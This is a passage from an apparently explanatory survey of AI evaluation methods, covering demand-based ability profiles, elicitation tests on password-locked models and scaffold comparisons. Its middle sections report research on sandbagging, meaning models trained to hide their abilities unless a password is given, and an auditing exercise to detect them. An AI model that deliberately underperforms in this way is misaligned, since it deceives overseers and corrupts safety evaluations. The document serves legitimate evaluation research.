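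Psychologists can accept this because human populations change slowly. The ADeLe Team, who developed the newer method, point out that AI populations don't. They cite studies using factor analysis, a related technique that looks for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. One study of language models found three abilities, another found one, and an analysis by Epoch AI found two. If every model in the sample has a skill, or none does, the technique can't detect it because the skill produces no differences between the models. The team similarly criticizes the single capability number of Ho and colleagues because its scale changes with the models and benchmarks used to calculate it. This is a bigger problem for describing what a particular model can do than for ranking models.

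### Difficulty rated in advance

Since the 1970s, psychometricians have had a partial answer to the objection of Voudouris and colleagues that difficulty inferred from failures can't explain those failures. In the linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer described in 1973, raters first list the features of each question, and its difficulty is a weighted sum of them:

b = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + …

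Here q is the amount of each feature and η is its weight. If each step in a calculation adds 0.5 to the difficulty and each carried digit adds 0.3, a calculation with four steps and two carries has a difficulty of 2.6. An evaluator can then predict success on a calculation that nobody has attempted. The weights still come from the test-takers' results, so this only partly answers Voudouris and colleagues. But evaluators can detect a bad theory of difficulty, because a feature that makes no difference will get a weight near zero. The model gives each test-taker only one ability, so it cannot produce a profile.

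*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts, which do allow several abilities. Experts specify which abilities, such as navigation or vision, each demand of a task calls on. Bayesian inference is then used to estimate a system's level on each ability from its successes and failures. The method is hard to use on thousands of varied questions because experts have to build the model and annotate the tasks by hand.

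Some of the same researchers had also found that ordinary ideas of difficulty were a poor guide to what language models could do. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found no range of easy tasks on which models were fully reliable. People's predictions of where the models would succeed also became less dependable as the models improved.

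### How ADeLe builds a profile

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) combined many separate abilities with automatic rating in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rated every question on 18 scales and added a percentage for how hard the answer is to guess. Their preprint appeared in March 2025, and *Nature* published an expanded version in April 2026.

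| Group | What the scales rate |
|---|---|
| Elemental abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
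| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |
| Extra percentage | Unguessability |

For each scale, a rubric describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example questions per level. A story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, so that Sally will look for it in the wrong place, might be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

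Zhou and colleagues want the levels to have a meaning that doesn't depend on which AI systems exist. At level *l*, a group of 10^*l* people should have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. At level 3 this requires about three in every thousand people to be able to answer, since 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 95%. At level 5 it requires about three in 100,000. But the ratings come from the rubrics, and they don't always fit this definition. One question is how long a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long becomes when it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm. Human raters and GPT-4o both rated it level 2 for mathematical knowledge, which by the definition means that between 3% and 26% of people should be able to answer it. The true share is probably much higher. It seems safer to read the levels as ordered steps than as population statistics.

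Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They gave GPT-4o one question and one rubric at a time and asked it to reason before choosing a level, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, then settled their differences with the Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching consensus. On an agreement index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally good, agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people before the consensus and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the consensus.

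Some of this agreement was easy to reach, because more than half of the 50 questions for modelling other minds needed none of that ability. An algebra problem with no characters in it, for example, is easy to rate. In every large disagreement about a question's main demand, GPT-4o rated the demand higher than people did. On a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, people saw no need for applied science, while GPT-4o rated the need at 4.

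To profile a system, the evaluator runs it on the whole set and plots its success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. A question can be hard for several reasons, so the plot for natural science at level 4 includes only questions rated 4 for natural science and no higher than 4 on any other scale. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. The evaluator then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the points. The ability score is roughly the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama's score for natural science was 4.3, so it should solve about half the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

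Llama averaged 62% on those 3,785 questions. If the evaluator added 500 copies of every level-5 question, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. The ability score therefore avoids much of the arbitrariness of a benchmark average.

The ability score can still hide differences between models. Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve of success against demand level. Over ten levels, the imaginary models Step (perfect up to level six and useless above it) and Flat (60% at every level) both have an area of 6, so an evaluator has to look at their curves to tell them apart. The score also depends on an assumption about untested levels, because the fitting procedure sets success to zero at an imaginary level 20. This substantially affects scores above 5, which the best models reached on some scales.

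### From a profile to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate profiles with a system that has four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the first, third and fourth demands. Its second ability is at level 2, but the task needs level 4, so they predict failure and name the second ability as the cause.

The prediction assumes that a strength can't make up for a weakness. One of the researchers' formulas shows how much this matters. It uses the Rasch curve to convert each gap between ability and demand into a probability, giving 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% for the four abilities, and then averages them. (The full formula also includes unguessability, which the four-ability example leaves out.) The ordinary average is 67%, and the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. Only the lowest probability, 12%, gives a confident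 prediction of failure. On real questions, the best average they tried was between the ordinary and geometric means, so strengths seem to compensate for weaknesses to some extent. For example, a model that doesn't remember a formula may be able to derive it.

For most of their predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead train an assessor, a small program that estimates the probability that a particular model will answer a particular question correctly. It takes the question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability as input and learns from that model's earlier successes and failures. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees and can learn when one demand matters more than another. Training took four seconds on a laptop chip.

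### Demands that distort a score

The list includes atypicality, volume and unguessability because they can change a score even when the ability that a benchmark is meant to test stays the same.

Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. A model may answer a common question from memory, which makes its reasoning look better than it is. It may then fail an unfamiliar version of the same question, which looks like a sudden loss of ability.

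Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to read and complete the task. Suppose a model gets single additions right 95% of the time. If one question contains ten additions and every answer must be correct, the success rate falls to 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, even though no single addition is harder. The ADeLe Team compares volume to the time horizon, which uses measured times instead of ratings.

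Unguessability is the percentage chance of being wrong when guessing or following obvious cues. It is 75 for a simple question with four options and 90 for one with ten. Adding options can therefore lower a model's score without requiring more knowledge.

### What the profiles showed about models and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from three families: OpenAI's models, Meta's Llama 3, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The models' overall scores ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for its early reasoning model o1.

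Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales. Reasoning models did better at logic, quantities, abstraction, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The last result is surprising, but for most models the curves for modelling other minds came from only about 340 questions. In both families where the researchers could compare sizes, the largest model scored little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

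These comparisons suggest what size and reasoning training do, but they don't isolate either. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o or o1, and the two may differ in other ways. Llama and Qwen also started from different training data. Training the same model with and without reasoning examples would give firmer evidence about reasoning training.

Evaluators can also use the ratings to check a benchmark before running any model on it. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with the demands that their questions covered well. They scored each benchmark by dividing the number of abilities it both claimed and measured by the number it either claimed or measured. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including the LSAT and SAT questions. An evaluator therefore can't read an LSAT score as a measure of logical reasoning,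 since the questions also require other abilities and may cover only a narrow range of difficulty, though the test can still be useful to a law school.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same approach to the dispute over whether language models can reason. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored nearly 100% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could conclude from the first score alone that the model can reason, or from the last that it can't. The scores are compatible because the problems differ in the reasoning they demand. GSM8K is at the low end of the reasoning scales, easy OlymMATH is mostly around level 3, and hard OlymMATH has many more questions at level 4. The model's ability lies between these extremes, where its success rate falls fastest.

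Their explanation of another well-known result is less well supported. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi and increased the number of discs or pieces. Reasoning models did well up to a certain size and then collapsed, which they took as evidence against genuine reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that the puzzles' ratings for reasoning stayed around levels 2 to 4 while volume varied widely, and they attribute the collapse mainly to volume. This is plausible because a longer solution has more steps that can go wrong, but the ratings for attention, comprehension and atypicality also varied widely, and nobody held those fixed while changing volume alone.

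### How well the ratings predict

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on new questions in three settings: tasks the assessor had seen in training, tasks held out of training, and whole benchmarks held out of training. They compared the demand-based assessor with two that worked from the text of the question. One was a Llama model they trained for the purpose, and the other was a random forest that used word embeddings (numbers representing the meanings of words). They also tried simpler sets of ratings, including GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

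The measure is AUROC, the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages below give more weight to more accurate models. The averages for the two text-based assessors come from the preprint, and the rest come from the *Nature* version.

| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
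|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Question text, trained Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text, word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama did as well as the full set of ratings, though it took 300 hours of computing on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, it lost more accuracy than the ratings did, probably because it had learned features of the text that were useful only in the old ones, and the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The demand-based assessor's probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained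 Llama.

On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating achieved about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing. For two of the four distilled Qwen models, it did marginally better than all 19 ratings together. The full profile does add information, and its advantage is larger on familiar tasks, but much of what carries over to a new benchmark seems to be information about how hard a question is overall.

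The performance of reasoning models was also harder to predict on new benchmarks, which matters because most leading models now reason. In the preprint's figures, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the set had too few very difficult questions and too little variety. They expect a broader set to close the gap, but have not yet shown that it would.

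Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, describes the predictions for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as about 88% accurate. That number appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. It is not the share of predictions that were right. An assessor that always predicted success would be right on 71% of GPT-4o's questions but have an AUROC of 0.5.

### Are these the right categories?

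The scales draw on human psychology, research on animal cognition and earlier classifications of AI tasks. Zhou and colleagues left out human categories that make little sense for a language model, such as processing speed, and concede that any such list reflects its makers' culture. Still, a machine's abilities may divide differently from a human's. The rating for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other ratings, so the questions offer limited evidence that these are separate abilities in a model.

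The best argument for the list is that it predicts better than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. This is stronger evidence that the list is useful for prediction than that each scale corresponds to something inside the model, since different lists could predict about equally well. The ADeLe Team considers the initial choice of categories fairly unimportant, provided that evaluators test which ones predict success.

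Researchers can also add scales to the list. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have used ADeLe's ratings in their work on propensities. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of ADeLe's co-authors, suggests that scales for propensities could help researchers test whether models are aligned with human intentions and whether people can control them.

### Can a language model do the rating?

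GPT-4o was both the main rater and one of the 15 models under test, and it was the most predictable of them. To check whether its ratings reflected its own difficulties, Zhou and colleagues repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, with almost the same AUROC (0.876 instead of 0.882), so its dual role probably did little to inflate the result. With a much smaller rater, Llama 3.1 8B, predictions were moderately worse for the 15 models as a whole.

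Competent raters may be harder to find for the top of the scale. ADeLe has few questions at level 5 or above, and the systems released since 2025 are much stronger than o1. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for the questions that now fall into the top category. People and models would then have to judge the demands of problems that very few people can solve. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence that these ratings are right, because both might misjudge a problem that neither could solve.

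### From prediction to explanation

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, at least in the preprint. In their four-ability example, they say the second ability *caused* the failure and improving it should bring success. But the evidence for real models is correlational. Questions with a high demand on one scale tend to have high demands on others, and the assessor learns from whatever combinations the benchmarks contain.

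The rating for knowing what one knows helped prediction most. That rating probably rises with several kinds of difficulty at once, since it would be odd if models failed chemistry and mathematics questions mainly because they misjudged the limits of their knowledge. A researcher could test this by writing pairs of questions that differ in a single demand, then checking whether success falls as the curve predicts. Hu and colleagues came closer to this kind of test when they supplied correct answers to earlier steps.

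ADeLe also varies only the demands of the task. Two wordings of a question would usually get the same ratings even if a model answered one correctly and failed the other. The study did not vary the tools, scaffold or token budget either, so an evaluator cannot use its curves to predict how much a better setup would raise a model's success rate. Giving a model a calculator would not change the quantitative demand of a long multiplication, but it could raise the model's success rate enough to require a new curve.

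## Testing elicitation on models whose hidden ability is known

A better prompt or a little further training often raises a model's score, but the evaluator still can't tell how much ability remains hidden. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems with a simple prompt, 55% with a better one, and 60% after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The model's limit may be 60%, or someone may find a way to reach 80% next year. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have drawn new abilities out of models long after their release.

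Researchers can test elicitation methods by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do well only when its prompt contains a password, so they know in advance how well it can do. They then try to recover that performance without the password and compare the result with the known level.

### How a password-locked model works

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but she may not paste in a French–English dictionary. The ability is hidden from her if such a prompt exists but she doesn't know it.

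Greenblatt and colleagues combined two sources of answers in one model. The strong answers usually came from a model with seven billion parameters that they had trained to do the task well. The weak answers came from a worse model, usually Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters. They then trained a third model on both:

- problem with password → strong answer
- problem without password → weak answer

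The password was an innocuous sentence at the start and end of the prompt. The finished model has a known floor, its score without the password, and a known ceiling, its score with it. An elicitation method can then be graded by the share of the gap it closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a score of 50% after elicitation, recovery is 30/40, or 75%.

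The main experiments covered programming problems, competition mathematics from MATH, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and critiques that explain what is wrong with a piece of code.

### What demonstrations recovered

On the three tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. An MMLU answer is a choice among four options, so it conveys at most two bits of information (log₂ 4), while a worked solution shows the model much more about what the evaluator wants.

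The study provides less evidence about prompting. The locked model gave weak answers on MMLU even though the prompts contained a solved question. But Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of clever prompts, because they made no special effort to train the models to resist such prompts.

Fine-tuning also recovered performance on problems unlike the ones in the demonstrations. Training on 512 examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. Training on one group of MMLU subjects usually restored performance on other groups too, though less evenly, even when each group had its own password.

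Recovery was incomplete in two situations. The first was code critique, where the model stayed well below its ceiling when it learned from reference critiques written by GPT-4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, had made the strong model better than those references, so they were probably worse than what the locked model could already write. Recovery was nearly complete when the locked model learned from the strong model's own critiques instead.

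The other situation was training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their ceilings, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this result to Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They conclude that a low score after such training is weaker evidence of a low ceiling than it appears. The problem will get worse as models become more capable than the people who write demonstrations for them.

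### Recovery from marking alone

An evaluator who can't write a good answer may still recognise one, so Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning. In one, expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this for 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 answers, compared with a handful of demonstrations.

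This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques when the weak answers were good enough to start from. It did much worse on MATH when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves those problems. The starting point matters because training needs correct answers to reinforce. If the locked model answers 10% of problems correctly, a round of 640 answers contains 64 correct ones on average, enough to fill the training set. If it answers 0.1% correctly, just over half of all rounds contain no correct answer. The score then stays near zero, as it would if the model had no hidden ability.

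### Why natural cases may be harder

A password lock is an artificial obstacle, and there are reasons to think it is an unusually easy one to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues list three:

- The lock may be a simple rule inside the model ("if no password, answer badly"), while a natural failure may depend on context in more complicated ways.
- The weak model had learned by imitating strong answers, so even its poor attempts gave reinforcement learning something to work with.
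- The researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the model for exactly these tasks, so it may have been closer to the surface than an ability picked up in general training.

The experiments also gave direct evidence that some locks were fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few weak answers slightly raised the score, even though those answers were no better than what the model was already producing. The researchers estimate that this effect explains only a small part of their results.

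Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of the objection that late fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. They trained small models from scratch on a toy task, applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards. The result weakens the objection, though a toy model with 18 million parameters is very different from a commercial one. They conclude that their results are more informative about deliberate concealment than about ordinary failures to find the right prompt.

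### The 2025 auditing exercise

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation on larger models and in more realistic conditions. They came from Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging, or concealing ability. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were both based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak did so only on InterCode CTF, a set of computer-security puzzles.

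| Model and test | Without password | With password | Original Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Cedar, InterCode CTF | 31% | 58% | 56% |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (science) | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Oak, InterCode CTF | 28% | 41% | 56% |

The investigators first tried prompting, using worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of them absurd, such as Bible verses. One prompt raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 8 points, out of the 13 that the password would have restored. But Cedar gained less from prompting than two ordinary models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B that the investigators used for comparison. Different models also responded to different prompts, so a gain on one model was weak evidence of what to expect from another.

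Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration worked much better. For each test, the investigators trained the model repeatedly on one successful solution by Claude Opus. Cedar always finished above its password score. In an analysis after the exercise, the same method raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 35 points, to about 63%.

By the formula above, Oak's recovery was 35/13, or 269%, so the password score was not an upper limit. About 13 of the 35 points had been behind the password. Another 15 are the gap between Oak's password score and the original Llama's score. Oak probably lost these when the team trained it, and the demonstration seems to have restored them. The remaining 7 put Oak above the original model. They may be a real improvement or luck, since the test has only 78 puzzles and the investigators kept whichever stage of training scored highest.

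Ordinary models improved too. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on part of BIG-Bench Hard. The investigators therefore couldn't treat a large gain as proof of concealment. The gains are still useful to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because they show that the first test underestimated the ordinary models as well. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers prioritize elicitation over detection for now.

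The demonstration had to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning question raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its security score. This is less encouraging than the transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found. It matters most for dangerous or open-ended work, where a correct demonstration may be hard to obtain. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model may disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working, and that models that conceal ability for their own reasons may be harder to unlock than models trained to follow a password.

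### No method wins every time

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found cases where fine-tuning did worse than prompting. It compared methods on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, each locked in two ways. The figures are accuracy after elicitation.

| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit breaking, base | Circuit breaking, instruct |
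|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| The paper's own method, which alters attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Fine-tuning alone would have missed much of what the password-locked models could do, and worked examples alone would have missed more than half of what the circuit-broken base model could do. Fine-tuning was also erratic. Over five trials of full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model, results had a spread of 17 points around an average of 28%. So although a single demonstration succeeded in the earlier studies, it is not guaranteed to work in general, and a low score from one method or one training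 run is weak evidence of the model's limit. Trying several methods and runs and reporting the best result is safer.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Researchers know that a password-locked model had the ability before they tried to elicit it. If fine-tuning raises the score of any other model, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

The best evidence that training reveals an ability the model already has is how little training it can take. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on strong answers to a tenth of the MATH problems, about 1,250, and it remained very bad at mathematics. A single demonstration was often enough to recover the locked model's ability. The two models differ in size, so the comparison isn't clean, but one worked solution can hardly contain the mathematics needed for thousands of other problems.

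*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* makes a similar point by restricting how much of the model can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold 400 bytes, which is enough to direct the model to knowledge it already has but not to store a new subject.

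Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a measurement. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 means 3 bits. They record the surprise at each new training example before the model learns from it, subtract the trained model's average surprise on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

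EDL = Σ (surprise at example i − final average surprise).

Suppose two models both start at 5 bits per example and finish at 1 bit after 100 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its total excess over the final 1 bit is 4 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average excess of 2 bits per example, so its total is about 200 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second absorbed about fifty times as much information. A low total suggests that training revealed an ability the model already had, and a high total suggests that training taught it a new one.

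One example can improve a model's answers a lot when the model's uncertainty is about what the user wants. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example answer shows which kind the user wants, and the model then uses arithmetic it could already do.

The most convincing test of the measure changes what the model has learned beforehand. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication reduced the information needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also reports that, across several model families and kinds of task, revealing an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level of performance.

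In the auditing exercise, however, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to 100%, including ordinary ones. The opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration taught the models a set of moves they could repeat to win every game. A small amount of training can reveal a broad ability or teach a narrow trick, and the only way to tell which is to test the model on new problems that the trick doesn't solve.

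A deeper objection is that if a small amount of training is enough to produce an ability, this shows only that the model lacked little. A model may know every step of a procedure and still be unable to combine them until it sees an example. If one demonstration supplies the missing connection, it has arguably taught the model something, even though most of the knowledge was already there. The pre-teaching experiments are consistent with this objection, since the prepared models needed less information but still needed some.

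*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) considers it unlikely that a model trained on a huge body of text has no ability relevant to a later task. If so, almost all fine-tuning reveals some existing ability, and calling a result "revealed" explains little. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes a narrower test, based on whether training makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely or extends what it can reach. "Reach" has to be defined for a given budget of attempts, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. An evaluator with a marking program can find a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts, but not one that appears once in a trillion.

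The information measure doesn't settle the matter either, because its value depends on the training method and it doesn't show how the model came to predict better. Some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Still, the evidence favours treating the difference as one of degree, measured by how much training is needed.

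How much the distinction matters depends on who will have the model. An ability that takes 500 demonstrations to bring out may be out of reach for people who use the model through a website, but not for those who can download its weights. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research, treats prompting and task-specific fine-tuning separately because they need different arguments to support a limit on risk. An evaluator can cover both cases by reporting the model's score with prompts alone, after training on one demonstration, and after training on several hundred.

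## Changing the software around the model: scaffold comparisons

A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software that controls what a model sees at each step, which tools it can use and when it has to stop. Evaluators often get a higher score by changing the scaffold without changing the model's weights. The reason for the improvement can be hard to identify, because a new scaffold usually comes with new tools, new prompts and a different token budget.

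### Three scaffolds on one task

Suppose a model receives a spreadsheet of a museum's paintings and must work out how many are older than the museum's current building. It has to read the file, look up the building's date and count the matching rows.

In ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), the model works in a single loop of writing down what to do next, calling a tool and reading the result. It might open the spreadsheet, search for the museum, find that the building opened in 1937, run a line of code to count the earlier paintings, and answer. The scaffold doesn't make it plan ahead or check its answer.

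A planner–actor–rater scaffold gives the model three roles in turn. As planner it lists the steps, as actor it carries them out with the tools, and as rater it accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. If the actor used the year the museum was founded instead of the year the building opened, the rater may notice. But the rater is the same model as the actor, so it may make the same mistake.

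In a planner–executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then uses tools to carry it out. This takes fewer steps than repeated review, but the model plans before it has seen the spreadsheet. If half the dates read "about 1930", the plan may not cover them.

### The GAIA comparison

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared these three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. He registered his hypotheses and design before collecting data. Five models attempted 53 questions at the easier level 1 and 86 at level 2, three times each with every scaffold, for a planned total of 6,255 runs.

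The table gives accuracy at level 2. A software defect ended some of the Claude models' runs early. The main figures leave those runs out, and the figures in brackets count them as failures.

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% (70%) | 82% (66%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% (62%) | 71% (60%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% (43%) | 24% (22%) |
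| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 percentage points. At level 1, though, its gap was only 3 points, while Haiku's was 25.

The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone will produce some gap. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differed by more than chance could explain at either level. Opus's gap at level 2 is too large to be chance, but its size and cause are uncertain.

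The size of the gap depends on how the spoiled runs are counted. Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the testing software did not recognise, which spoiled 43 of Opus's 258 planner–actor–rater runs at level 2. The true gap is 14 points if all 43 would have failed anyway, and 31 if all would have succeeded. Leaving them out gives 28, which assumes that they were no harder than the rest. They may have been harder, because the error tended to occur after the software had trimmed the record of earlier steps, which happens in long runs.

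The cause is uncertain because the scaffolds did not have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated page by page. The other two had a text editor and a search tool, which used the model provider's own search service if there was one. Opus's 28 points may therefore come from better search as much as from planning and review. Starace points out that only the planner–actor–rater and planner–executor scaffolds can be compared cleanly. Opus's scores with those two differ by about one point.

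Other details of the runs are hard to interpret for the same reason. At level 2, models made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 9 with the planner–actor–rater and 6 with the planner–executor. After a tool error, they still reached the right answer 38%, 57% and 51% of the time, respectively. Planning may have reduced the number of calls, but one search can also replace several pages of browsing.

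Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before answering, but turned this off to control costs. A model that already plans in its own reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the results may not apply to how people now use these models. Of the planned runs, 348 did not finish, all of them with Claude models. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

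### Do stronger models depend less on their scaffold?

Starace predicted that more capable models would gain less from structured scaffolds because they should need less help. He rejected the prediction because Opus, the strongest Claude model, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds at level 2. When he counted the spoiled runs as failures, however, Haiku had the largest gap between scaffolds at that level (20 points), followed by Gemini (17) and Opus (14).

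The comparison with equal tools fits the original prediction better, at least among the Claude models. The difference between planner–actor–rater and planner–executor was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. Haiku did badly when it had to follow a plan it had written without tools. Gemini doesn't fit the pattern, because it is a strong model and did 11 points better with the planner–executor.

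Evidence from a larger comparison is also mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Under one scoring rule, stronger models' scores varied much less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). When only full marks counted, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16. A model that scores near the maximum has little room to vary, and the number of such models depends on the scoring rule and the difficulty of the tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a strong model needs less elicitation, but the GAIA results don't show that it needs more.

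The differences between model families are clearer. At level 2, excluding the spoiled runs, the planner–actor–rater scaffold beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models. The advantage was 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, which could be luck. The change of tools may have helped the Claude models more than the others. An evaluator who found the best scaffold for Claude and used it for Gemini would have scored Gemini 11 points below its best.

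### An earlier gap on software repair

An older example shows a gap of about the same size. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple scaffold. The scaffold had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public entry using the same model had solved 62.2%.

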